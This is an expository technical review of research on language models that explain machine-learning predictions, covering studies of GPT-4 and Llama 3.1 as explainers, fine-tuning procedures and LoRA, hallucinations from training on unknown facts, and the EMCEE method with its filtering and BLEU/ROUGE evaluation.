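General-purpose language models can already explain many subjects without special training. *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (Li, Alshomary and Muresan, 2024) compared GPT-4 with the experts in the *Wired* videos, using their conversations with college students on 11 scientific and technical topics. For each of 104 student turns, three annotators ranked three possible replies: the expert's own, one GPT-4 wrote from the preceding conversation, and one it wrote when also given the sequence of explanatory acts in the expert's reply, such as an analogy or a definition question.

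| Reply | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 18% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-4 with a list of acts | 33% | 23% |

The annotators preferred plain GPT-4's replies mainly because they were more concise; replies written to follow the list averaged about ten words longer. When annotators preferred the longer reply, they often praised it for asking a question that made the student think.

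The comparison put the experts at a disadvantage. Their replies were transcribed speech from a video, which usually reads worse than written prose. GPT-4 also never had to carry a conversation, because every exchange before its reply came from the expert and the student. The annotators rated replies on eight qualities, including coherence, conciseness and engagement, but not accuracy. Agreement among all three annotators was low, with a score of 0.167. The study is good evidence that GPT-4 could write an attractive next message, but it provides no evidence about whether a student would have understood more.

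### Telling a model to check understanding

In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 participants online and kept 277. Each had up to 15 minutes to learn about the board game Quarto, the formation of black holes, or the human sleep cycle by talking to Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and then took a test.

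In half of the conversations, the model had a one-sentence prompt to act as an explainer. In the other half, its prompt also included instructions to monitor what the user understood, by asking diagnostic and verification questions, and to adapt its explanations accordingly. This prompt defined both tasks and included an instruction not to mention them.

Participants rated their own comprehension and motivation before and after the conversation. Afterwards, they also judged 14 statements as correct or incorrect, answered five multiple-choice questions that required applying their knowledge, and rated how well the model responded to them. The team retrained the classifier from the Reddit study to label the turns.

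| Measure | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from the participant | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Sentences per reply | 17.8 | 12.0 |
| Participants' rating of the model's responsiveness (1–5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Self-rated comprehension, before and after (1–5) | 2.4 → 3.7 | 2.5 → 3.8 |
| Statements judged correctly | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Application questions answered correctly | 67.0% | 69.5% |

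When prompted to check understanding, the model tested prior knowledge more often and asked more questions, and participants contributed more information and feedback in return. Their ratings show that they noticed the difference, but they didn't do significantly better on either test.

Adaptation was much less reliable than checking. Fichtel and colleagues found 14 dialogues with the detailed prompt in which participants had signalled that they didn't understand, and measured whether the model's next explanations became easier to read. On an index of text complexity, the explanations became about 15% simpler for sleep and 14% simpler for black holes, but 38% more complex for Quarto. This evidence is weak because the sample is small and the dialogues were identified by a classifier of a kind that had trouble recognising non-understanding in 5-Levels.

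Even with 12 sentences per reply, the model tended to lecture. One participant, who had never heard of black holes and was talking to the version with the short prompt, got a long answer and asked to "take it bit by bit". Other people may not ask for shorter answers. In a pilot study that told people they were talking to a chatbot, one participant assumed its long answers couldn't be changed, and another blamed themselves for not knowing enough afterwards.

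With the detailed prompt, more participants did very well on the comprehension test, but more also did badly. Fichtel and colleagues take this as a sign that checking helped some people, but it could equally have confused others. Participants who explained more themselves scored slightly higher, perhaps because explaining helped them or because they already knew more. Nobody tested their knowledge beforehand, and guessing would get half the statements right, so the scores don't show how much anyone learned from either version.

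GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are old models as of October 2026, and newer ones may well adapt better. Evaluation will probably still be difficult, because a model can behave responsively without improving the listener's measured understanding. For example, it can ask a good question and then make poor use of the answer.

### Could move labels select training data?

A builder who wants an explainer model to check understanding could use the labels to select training turns, for example by dropping small talk and keeping turns that test what the user knows, or could keep every turn and give some more weight. In 5-Levels, 56 of the 790 expert turns (7%) test understanding. Counting each of them three times would raise their share to 19%.

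Training a model on labelled dialogues to explain AI systems is only a proposal, and no published experiment appears to have tried it. Li and colleagues put labels into a prompt, and Alshomary and colleagues used them to predict quality. The closest precedent is in tutoring, where *ConvoLearn* (2026) describes 2,134 partly synthetic dialogues, labelled for different dimensions of teaching, and a first attempt to fine-tune a model on them.

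Labelling the 60 conversations about heatmaps by hand would be affordable. They contain almost as many turns as 5-Levels, which the five freelancers labelled in a total of 85 hours for $1,115. Automatic labelling would be riskier, because conversations about heatmaps would be new to the classifiers. When Alshomary and colleagues trained classifiers on 5-Levels alone and tested them on Reddit, the average F1 for explanation moves was at most 0.18, compared with up to 0.39 for classifiers trained on Reddit.

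A bigger problem is that a label doesn't show whether the move was right at that moment. A model trained on many extra questions that check understanding may learn to ask them at regular intervals, whatever the user has just said. Fichtel and colleagues got a model to check more often with a prompt alone, but the extra checking didn't raise average test scores. Move labels also don't show whether an answer is true, so someone would have to verify the selected turns separately.

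Selecting whole exchanges would probably work better than selecting single turns. The builder could look for exchanges where the user reveals a misconception, the expert responds to it, and the user then gets a related question right. The existing general corpora have few of these. Explainees signal that they don't understand only 16 times in 5-Levels, and on Reddit more than half of such signals are in dialogues with the lowest score. A sensible first step would be to label the 60 heatmap conversations by hand and count how often the experts checked understanding. If they almost never did, giving those turns more weight would just repeat a handful of examples, and the builder would need new recordings.

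## How is a language model fine-tuned on explanation dialogues?

The builder gives the language model everything the expert could see when writing a reply and trains it to produce that reply. This basic procedure is the same however the builder selects the conversations. Nobody appears to have published a model fine-tuned on the 60 heatmap conversations. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their model on generated conversations, but the procedure would work the same way on recorded ones.

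### From a dialogue to training examples

Every expert reply becomes the target of one training example, and everything before it becomes the input. For a conversation about the cat photo, one example could look like this:

| Part | Content | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The purpose of the conversation is to help the user understand the explanation. | No |
| Background | The classifier sorts photos, it is a Swin Transformer, and Grad-CAM produced this heatmap. | No |
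| Earlier messages | Everything the user and the expert have written so far | No |
| Latest message | The user asks whether the camera measured heat. | No |
| Expert's reply | Nobody measured heat, and red marks the regions that mattered most. | Yes |

The instruction and background follow Zhang and colleagues' prompt. The researchers used the same prompt to train the model and in its conversations with users.

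A conversation of 27 turns yields about 14 examples, and the whole corpus yields about 820. Software can instead process each conversation in one pass and add up the losses for all the expert's replies. The total loss is the same as with separate examples, because a language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it.

The target should include the marker that ends the expert's turn, so that the model learns when to stop. Someone should also correct factual errors in the experts' replies before training, since the model will imitate those too. The context has to contain whatever the expert was looking at. If that was a heatmap, a model that processes images can receive it directly, while a text-only model needs a description or a table of scores.

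### The loss

The loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicted the expert's reply. Let $w_1, \dots, w_T$ be all the tokens of the conversation, including the context. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the expert wrote token $w_t$, and 0 otherwise. The loss is the negative log-probability of the expert's tokens:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\ln P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Suppose a user asks whether the camera measured heat, and the expert replies "It did not". Treat each word as one token. Before training, the model might give "It" a probability of 0.5, "did" a probability of 0.2 after "It", and "not" a probability of 0.9 after "It did". The loss is then

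$$-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.9 = 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 2.41$$

Most of this loss comes from "did", perhaps because the model gave "measured" a higher probability as the word after "It". The training software adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, so that the expert's words become more probable. If the three probabilities rise to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.84. The software repeats this for one small batch of examples after another, and a full pass through the data is called an epoch.

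Researchers often report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to the average uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. In the example, perplexity falls from 2.2 to 1.3.

These probabilities depend on the user's question, which is part of the model's input, but the loss excludes the question's tokens. Including them would also train the model to write what the user wrote, such as that red means warm.

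A low loss doesn't mean the answers are true. "It did" differs from the expert's reply by one word but means the opposite, whereas "Nobody measured any heat" means the same as the expert's reply but shares no words with it. The loss also doesn't measure whether the user understood the reply, and training the model to be understood would require a different kind of training. During training, the earlier replies in the conversation are always the expert's, but in use they are the model's own, so it may have to recover from its own mistakes without having seen an example of that.

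### Low-rank adaptation

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small correction to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA uses

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

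Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The builder chooses a small rank $r$, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Because $B$ starts as all zeros, the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

In GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a typical matrix has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million weights. With a rank of 4, $B$ and $A$ together have 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 weights, about 1,500 times fewer. Hu and colleagues corrected only two matrices in each layer, so they trained about 10,000 times fewer weights than the whole model has. The corrections took up 35 megabytes, while a full copy of the model took up 350 gigabytes. A builder could therefore keep one language model and a small file of corrections for each field, such as one for medical classifiers and one for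 loans.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open model that takes images and text, using LoRA with a rank of 128, a batch size of 32 and three epochs in each round of training. They trained only the part that produces language and left the image encoder unchanged. This training could change what the model wrote about a heatmap, but if the image encoder doesn't capture where a yellow outline runs, the training probably can't fix that.

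### What imitation can teach

A model can learn the experts' tone as well as their brevity. It can learn to ask the user a question in return if the experts did so often enough. It can also learn to correct a misconception, such as the belief that red in a heatmap means warm, because the experts encountered it several times and the same correction works for any heatmap.

Statements about a particular classifier don't transfer in this way. If the builder leaves the heatmaps out of the training context, nothing in the input supports an expert's reply that the cat's head was the most important region. Training can then lower the loss on that reply only by making the model favor the region experts usually name. As a result, the model might tell every user that the head mattered most. *PRISM* (2026) describes the general problem that imitating fixed answers can push a model to make confident statements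 about things it hasn't reliably learned.

The language model therefore needs information about the explained model's behaviour in its context. Several recent systems that turn SHAP scores into prose supply the scores as text. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) puts them in a table in the prompt so that the language model doesn't have to read them off a plot. The table in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) lists each feature's SHAP score, value, average value and description. The language model needs the average to tell whether a value is unusual. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) adds scores for the explanation's fidelity and stability, which would help answer the questions about reliability that the professionals had in the 2022 interviews.

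A fine-tuned model needs this information during both training and use. The training data should also include questions that can't be answered from the context, with replies that say so. Otherwise the model has no example of how to respond when a user asks about something the heatmap doesn't show, such as whether the classifier used the colour of the cat's eyes.

### Training on facts that the model doesn't know

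Experts also state general facts, such as how LIME works, and the language model may not know all of them. Fine-tuning it on facts it doesn't know can make it less accurate about other things.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with short factual questions. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

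The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned the unknown ones, it got worse at questions it had previously answered correctly. One version was trained only on unknown facts, then tested on other facts that the original model had known well. It scored 95.6% when training stopped at the best point, but 55.8% after 50 epochs, by which time it had memorised its training data.

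Stopping training early avoided most of the damage. Another remedy was to replace the answers the model didn't know with "I don't know". When half the training facts were unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model then answered only 59% of all the questions.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in newer open models. Accuracy on known facts left out of the fine-tuning data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the fine-tuning data contained only known facts.

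They attribute this to new facts interfering with similar ones the model has already stored. After learning that the invented city of "Bergadena" is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Accuracy fell by 39 points after the model learned a million facts about invented cities with realistic names, but by at most four points when the names were random codes.

Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies that worked well. One was to train only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. The model kept its old knowledge and learned the question format, but picked up hardly any new facts. The other was self-distillation, which penalises the model when its predictions drift from those of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the 15-point loss to about two points and still let the model learn. LoRA, which trains few weights, protected existing knowledge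 little better than ordinary fine-tuning did.

How the new facts are distributed matters too. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented people with four attributes, such as their university and year of birth. If every training fact about one attribute was new, even a small number of these facts seriously increased hallucination. Adding a small amount of already known material towards the end of training reversed much of the increase, although *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that mixing old material into the training data helped only partly.

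Everything the experts said about a newly published explanation method would be new to the language model, so it is probably safer to put a description of the method in the model's context.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied the longer answers that developers use to train chatbots, rather than short questions. They checked every claim in 3,468 training answers by asking the model, before fine-tuning, about it in five different ways, and removed the claims it could not recall consistently. They didn't count claims supplied in the prompt as unknown, which is another reason to put the static explanation in the context.

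The cleaned data made a small model more accurate but much more likely to refuse requests. When asked for biographies of 500 people, it got 56% of its claims right, compared with 36% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it refused 252 requests, compared with four, and the total number of correct claims fell by half. Partial cleaning may not help much. In a separate comparison, models got about 39% of claims right when half or none of the factual claims in their training answers were known, and 52% when all were known.

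These experiments used facts about people, places and similar topics, and none involved explanation dialogues. Large current models can probably already describe how LIME and Grad-CAM work, so the danger is greatest with small models, new explanation methods and facts about one specific classifier.

### Fine-tuning a model to explain battery health

Bokstaller, Altheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability*, fine-tuned a language model to explain another system's predictions. That system predicts a rechargeable battery's state of health (its condition compared with when it was new) from features such as the battery's type and use. To explain the predictions, they used the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and trained it with LoRA at rank 8 in three steps.

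The team first trained the model for three epochs on ordinary text about the field. They collected ten documents about SHAP and ten about batteries from the web, and kept one on each topic for testing.

The second step was meant to teach the model how the battery predictor behaves in general. The researchers analysed SHAP scores across all their data, looked at how the 15 most important features influenced each other, and repeated the analysis for each type of battery. They put the findings in a single document and trained the model on it for another three epochs.

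In the third step, the model trained for 20 epochs on automatically generated questions and answers. Each example contained an instruction, a short description of the data, the 20 most important features with their values and SHAP scores, and the correct answer. The team doesn't report how many examples it generated. None of the three steps used recorded conversations between experts and laypeople.

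After each step, the team tested the model on four texts it had not trained on. Lower numbers are better.

| Stage | SHAP guide (perplexity) | Battery articles (perplexity) | Summary of SHAP findings (perplexity) | Questions and answers (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.76 | 8.94 | 11.44 | 2.56 |
| After domain text | 5.32 | 7.91 | 9.94 | 2.31 |
| After SHAP findings | 5.32 | 7.93 | 9.81 | 2.31 |
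| After questions and answers | 5.35 | 7.92 | 9.93 | 1.12 |

Training on the document about the predictor's general behaviour barely changed the model's results, even on a paraphrase of that document. Bokstaller and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned most of the findings from the domain text. Three epochs on one document may also have been too little training.

The question-and-answer training step halved the loss on text of the same kind. If the loss is the usual average per token, perplexity fell from about 10 to 3. But the test questions came from the same automatic process as the training questions, so the model may mainly have learned the typical wording of the answers that process produces. The team didn't measure whether the model's answers matched the SHAP scores, and noted that the chatbot sometimes hallucinated and had trouble with technical terms.

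Before the team built the chatbot, sixteen experts rated the importance of the project's goals in interviews. The main test with users was an online survey with 61 participants. They saw a SHAP plot, then an explanation from the chatbot without fine-tuning, then one from the fine-tuned chatbot. They rated how clear and interpretable each was and how much effort it took. The fine-tuned chatbot did best, especially among people with little experience of AI.

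Participants all saw the three explanations in the same order and had already seen the prediction twice when they read the fine-tuned chatbot's explanation. That alone could have made the chatbot's explanation seem clearer. The ratings also don't show whether anyone understood the predictor better, or which of the three steps helped. Bokstaller and colleagues conclude from the perplexity results that prompting alone can't make the model accurate enough, but they don't report a comparison with a model that had the same documents in its prompt and no fine-tuning.

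The third step is still a useful template because every example includes the SHAP scores that the answer depends on. A builder with recorded dialogues could keep this format and replace the generated answers with the experts' answers.

### Splitting 60 conversations

When the builder divides the corpus into training and test sets, each conversation must go entirely into one set. If a conversation's fifth reply were in the test set and its ninth in the training set, the input for the ninth would contain the fifth, and the model would be tested on a reply that had appeared in its training data.

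Messages from one participant should also stay in the same set, because people repeat their habits and misconceptions. This happens automatically in the heatmap corpus, where 60 people had one conversation each. The experts are harder to separate. If the same expert wrote replies in both sets, the model could score well partly because it learned that person's style. New collections should therefore record who wrote each reply.

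A stricter test is to train on the 30 LIME conversations and test on the 30 about Grad-CAM, then do the reverse. This would distinguish a model that has learned to use the context, which should cope fairly well with the unfamiliar method, from one that has memorised sentences about LIME. Gekhman and colleagues similarly kept seven kinds of fact out of training, and found that training on unknown facts harmed performance on those too. Zhang and colleagues included both LIME and Grad-CAM in their generated training data, so their test on the human conversations doesn't show how the model would handle a new method.

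With so little data, the model may overfit, memorising the training examples instead of learning patterns it can apply to new ones. If 48 conversations go into training, they provide about 660 replies, or 21 batches of 32 per epoch, and after 20 epochs the model would have seen every reply 20 times. When a model overfits, the loss usually keeps falling on the training data but rises on a separate validation set. The builder should stop training when the validation loss starts to rise.

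A few hundred replies may still be enough to teach a style. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues made LIMA, a competitive assistant, by fine-tuning a language model on 1,000 high-quality examples, as Gekhman and colleagues discuss. The 820 expert replies are almost as many, but they come from only 60 conversations, so they vary much less than 820 replies from separate conversations would.

Testing is also difficult. If 48 conversations go into training and six into validation, only six remain for the test, and one unusual participant could change the result. Cross-validation makes better use of the corpus. The builder divides it into ten groups of six, trains ten models, and tests each on a group it has not seen, so every conversation is used for testing once. LoRA keeps the computation for ten training runs manageable. The margin of error should still be based on the 60 conversations rather than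 the 820 replies, because replies within a conversation depend on each other.

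## Can generated conversations make up for the shortage of expert ones?

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained an explainer model on generated conversations. They used the 60 expert conversations as examples and tests, without training the model to reproduce them. In their method, EMCEE (fEw-shot Multi-round ConvErsational Explanation), a language model writes conversations between a layperson and an assistant, a second model picks out answers that look false, and the first model trains on the rest.

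| Use | Expert conversations |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt when generating training data | 2 (one on LIME, one on Grad-CAM) |
| Examples in the prompt when testing | 6 |
| Validation | 10 |
| Testing | 42 |
| Target replies for training | 0 |

### Five rounds of generating, filtering and fine-tuning

EMCEE starts from LLaVA-1.5. The prompt describes a chat between a curious, well-educated user and a helpful assistant. It then gives the task, the classifier, a photo, the label, the static explanation and a short description of the explanation method, and ends where the user's first message would begin. LLaVA-1.5 then generates both sides of the conversation.

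Each round has three steps:

1. The model writes 2,000 conversations, 500 each about LIME, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SHAP.
2. A hallucination detector classifies every answer as true or false, and the software deletes the false ones together with their questions.
3. The team fine-tunes the model on the remaining text with LoRA.

The next round started from the fine-tuned model, which wrote 2,000 new conversations. The team reused no data from earlier rounds. It chose five rounds because that worked best on the validation conversations, so the final model had learned from whichever of the 10,000 generated conversations were kept.

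During generation and fine-tuning, the prompt contained either one expert conversation or none, chosen at random. The corpus has no expert conversations about Integrated Gradients or SHAP, so for half of the generated data the model had no expert example about the method being explained.

The model also has to write the user's side of the conversation. Most text about heatmaps comes from people who understand them, so a language model may rarely write a user who mistakenly thinks red means warm. Developers could check this by comparing the generated questions with the 397 that participants asked the human experts in the 2023 experiment.

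### The repetition penalty

A model that writes thousands of conversations from similar prompts tends to repeat itself. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this with a repetition penalty, which makes words less likely once they have appeared. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and the software converts the logits into probabilities. With the penalty, the probability of token $i$ is

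$$p_i = \frac{\exp\bigl(z_i/(T+\theta\cdot \mathbb{1}(i\in G))\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl(z_j/(T+\theta\cdot \mathbb{1}(j\in G))\bigr)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the token's logit and $G$ is the set of tokens that have already appeared. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(i \in G)$ is 1 for tokens in $G$ and 0 for others. The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice is, and $\theta$ is the strength of the penalty. The team set $T$ to 1.2 and $\theta$ to 1.1.

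Suppose the model is choosing between "heatmap", which has already appeared and has a logit of 4, and "overlay", which is new and has a logit of 3. Without the penalty, the software divides both logits by 1.2, and "heatmap" gets a probability of 70%. With the penalty, it divides the logit of "heatmap" by 2.3 and that of "overlay" still by 1.2. The results are 1.74 and 2.5, so the probability of "heatmap" falls to 32%.

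But logits can be negative, and a negative number becomes larger (closer to zero) when divided by 2.3 instead of 1.2. If "heatmap" had a logit of −4 and "overlay" a logit of −3, the penalty as printed would raise the probability of "heatmap" from 30% to 68%. The sign of a logit is also fairly arbitrary, because adding the same number to all logits leaves ordinary probabilities unchanged. Subtracting 7 from both logits in the first example gives −3 and −4. Without the penalty, "heatmap" still has a probability of 70%, but the penalty now raises it to 88%.

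The usual repetition penalty avoids the first of these problems. *CTRL* (2019), an early source of the idea, recommends a strength of about 1.2. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the software divides a used token's logit by the penalty if the logit is positive and multiplies it by the penalty if the logit is negative, so the logit falls either way. With a strength of 1.1, the probability of "heatmap" in the first example would fall only from 70% to 63%. Since 1.1 is a typical setting for this version, the team's software may have used this version instead of the printed formula. Its effect still depends on where zero lies on the logit scale. According to *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026), penalties that subtract a fixed amount avoid the side effects it measured.

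The paper also defines $G$ inconsistently, in one place as the tokens from earlier turns and in another as the tokens from all conversations generated in the current round. If $G$ covers only the current conversation, the penalty can't stop 2,000 conversations from resembling each other. If it covers the whole round, almost every common word will be in it after a few dozen conversations. The formula would then treat all these words alike and mainly make the text more random. Anyone reproducing EMCEE should therefore test several versions of the penalty.

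### Filtering out false answers

The team trained the hallucination detector, a BERT model, on 1,500 sentences, half true and half false. Students picked 250 true sentences about machine learning from their class notes and wrote a false counterpart for each. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote 500 true sentences about explainable AI and a false version of each, and experts checked the results. For example, one true sentence is that LIME can explain any model it can probe with altered inputs, and its false counterpart is that LIME only works on models designed for it.

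The team used 80% of the sentences for training and kept the other 300 for validation and testing. The detector was right on 79.5% of the test sentences. With so few sentences, the margin of error is at least five percentage points.

Suppose LLaVA-1.5 writes 1,000 answers, 30% of them are false, and the detector is equally accurate on true and false answers.

| | Kept | Deleted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
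| True answers | 556 | 144 | 700 |
| False answers | 62 | 238 | 300 |
| All answers | 618 | 382 | 1,000 |

If 30% of the generated answers are false, filtering lowers that share to about 10% but also removes a fifth of the true answers. The 30% is an assumption, because the team did not report how many generated answers were false or how many the detector removed.

The detector may well be less accurate on conversations than on its test sentences. It receives the answer without the question, so it can't distinguish a "Yes, that's right" that confirms a fact from one that confirms the mistaken idea that red means warm. It doesn't receive the heatmap either, so it can't check an answer's claim that the classifier relied on the cat's ears.

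The detector may also have learned to react to certain words. In the six pairs of example sentences that Zhang and colleagues print, three of the false sentences contain the word "only", and none of the true ones do. The four removed answers they print all contain "no" or "not". One of these falsely claims that Grad-CAM has no limitations, but another calls SHAP relatively simple, which is a matter of opinion. These examples are too few to prove much, but a detector that treats negation as a sign of falsehood would tend to remove answers that correct a misconception, such as "No, the camera did not measure heat".

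### What deleting a turn does to the rest of the conversation

The model wrote each message with the whole earlier conversation in its context. When the software deletes a question and its answer, it leaves the later messages unchanged, even if they refer to the deleted text. For example, if the detector removes an answer that mentions "perturbations" and the user then asks what perturbations are, the training data will contain a question about a word that nobody has used.

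Removing a false claim can also leave behind later replies that depend on it. If the assistant claims that red marks the warmest parts of the cat, the user might ask whether the method would work in the dark, and the assistant might reply, "Yes, it would." The detector could remove the claim about warmth but keep the reply, because nothing in the reply itself is false.

In the example above, the detector removes 38% of the answers, so a conversation with ten answers would lose about four. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) points out that such problems are hard to detect from isolated turns but add up over a conversation. Its method selects whole dialogues rather than single turns, and models trained on these dialogues did better than models trained on data selected by other methods.

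A builder has several alternatives to deleting single turns. Ending each conversation at the first flagged answer would keep the text coherent, but at a removal rate of 38%, conversations would keep fewer than two answers on average. The builder could also leave the flagged answer in the context and exclude it from the loss. The model would not learn to write that answer, but it would still learn from later answers that build on it. The cleanest option is probably to check every answer during generation and have the generating model rewrite any that fails before the conversation continues. This takes more computation, and the detector's mistakes would still affect the data. Zhang and colleagues did not compare these options.

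### How BLEU and ROUGE compare two replies

The team tested EMCEE by having it reply to the questions in the 42 test conversations and comparing its replies with the experts'. They used BLEU and ROUGE, two families of scores from 0 to 1 based on shared words.

BLEU measures how much of the model's reply also occurs in the expert's. For sequences of $n$ consecutive words, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the model's sequences that also appear in the expert's reply. BLEU-$N$ combines the precisions for all lengths up to $N$:

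$$\text{BLEU-}N = B \cdot (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_N)^{1/N}$$

The factor $B$ lowers the score if the model's reply is shorter than the expert's. Without it, a model could score well by writing only a few words that are likely to match the expert's.

ROUGE was originally designed to measure the reverse, which is how much of the expert's reply reappears in the model's. ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-3 count sequences of one, two and three words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appear in both replies in the same order, even if other words come between them.

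Suppose the expert wrote "the camera did not measure heat", and a model replies "the camera did measure heat". All five words in the model's reply occur in the expert's, as do three of its four word pairs. BLEU-2 is 0.71 after the deduction for length, and ROUGE-1 is 0.83. Another model replies "nobody used a heat sensor". This reply is correct, but it shares only the word "heat" with the expert's, so BLEU-2 is 0 and ROUGE-1 is 0.17.

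Overlap scores are somewhat informative over hundreds of replies, because a model that discusses the right topic, uses the right terms and writes replies of about the right length will score higher than one that doesn't. But the scores don't measure whether a reply is true or whether a user would understand it, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that high overlap does not guarantee understanding or coherence.

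### EMCEE's scores

The team reports that EMCEE improved on LLaVA-1.5 by 81.6% in BLEU and 80.5% in ROUGE when the prompt included two expert conversations. Each figure is the average relative gain across four versions of the score.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5 | EMCEE | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.216 | 0.306 | 41% |
| BLEU-2 | 0.133 | 0.234 | 76% |
| BLEU-3 | 0.099 | 0.195 | 97% |
| BLEU-4 | 0.081 | 0.172 | 112% |
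| ROUGE-1 | 0.337 | 0.463 | 38% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.147 | 0.296 | 102% |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.101 | 0.245 | 142% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.288 | 0.405 | 41% |

The relative gains are largest where LLaVA-1.5 started lowest. BLEU-4 more than doubled, but only to 0.17. That score may not be bad, because a question can have many good answers and the corpus contains only one. Judging it would require scoring a second human expert's answers against the first's, which nobody has done.

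The number of examples in the prompt also made a large difference.

| Expert conversations in the prompt | LLaVA-1.5, BLEU-4 | EMCEE, BLEU-4 | LLaVA-1.5, ROUGE-L | EMCEE, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.106 | 0.251 | 0.342 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.162 | 0.232 | 0.401 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.172 | 0.288 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.157 | 0.271 | 0.388 |

Putting two expert conversations in the prompt raised LLaVA-1.5's BLEU-4 from 0.010 to 0.081 without any training. EMCEE scored only slightly higher, 0.106, with no examples in the prompt. Two conversations can't teach a model much about machine learning, so LLaVA-1.5's improvement probably comes mostly from copying the experts' style, such as their short replies and recurring phrases. Part of EMCEE's gain may also come from copying style, because the model often wrote its training data with an expert conversation in the prompt. Fine-tuning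 on that data could teach it to use the experts' style without examples. Copying would raise scores even more if the same experts wrote both the examples and the test replies.

The test conversations cover only LIME and Grad-CAM, so the scores don't measure performance on Integrated Gradients or SHAP, the subjects of half the training data.

### Which parts of the method mattered

The team also trained versions of EMCEE with one component missing and tested them with two expert conversations in the prompt.

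| Version | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 without training | 0.216 | 0.081 | 0.337 | 0.288 |
| One round only | 0.281 | 0.147 | 0.420 | 0.376 |
| No repetition penalty | 0.282 | 0.166 | 0.422 | 0.380 |
| No hallucination detector | 0.273 | 0.141 | 0.416 | 0.363 |
| Full EMCEE | 0.306 | 0.172 | 0.463 | 0.405 |

The first round produced 72% of the full improvement in BLEU-4, and the other four rounds, with 8,000 more generated conversations, produced the rest. A developer with a small budget could reasonably stop after the first round.

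Removing the detector lowered the scores most. The paper reports a loss of 10.7% in BLEU and 15.3% in ROUGE, but the BLEU figure is for BLEU-1 alone. Averaging all four versions of BLEU, as the paper does for ROUGE, gives a loss of about 15% there too. Even without the detector, the model kept about two thirds of the BLEU-4 improvement. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on removing false answers, which fits the idea that the model mainly learned style.

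Removing the repetition penalty lowered BLEU-4 by less than 4%. The team reports no margins of error or repeated training runs, so a difference this small could be due to chance. The team also relied on BLEU and ROUGE to show that the penalty helped, and didn't directly measure the variety of the generated conversations, for example by counting distinct phrases.

### Sixty answers rated by people

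Word overlap can't show whether EMCEE's answers are true, so the team also had people rate some of them. The answers came from the 40 conversations in the 2025 user study, in which participants talked to either EMCEE or LLaVA-1.5. The team randomly drew ten answers per model for each of three kinds of question. Three annotators judged whether each answer was factually correct and whether it was easy to understand.

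| Kind of question | Correct, LLaVA-1.5 | Correct, EMCEE | Understandable, LLaVA-1.5 | Understandable, EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General concepts | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| The explanation on the screen | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Questions that went further | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

On average, the annotators rated 83% of EMCEE's answers as correct, compared with 72% of LLaVA-1.5's. Zhang and colleagues credit the detector, which is plausible, but they did not have anyone rate a version trained without it. EMCEE's largest gain in clarity was on questions about the explanation on the screen. The team attributes this to the generated conversations, in which both questions and answers were written with a static explanation in the prompt.

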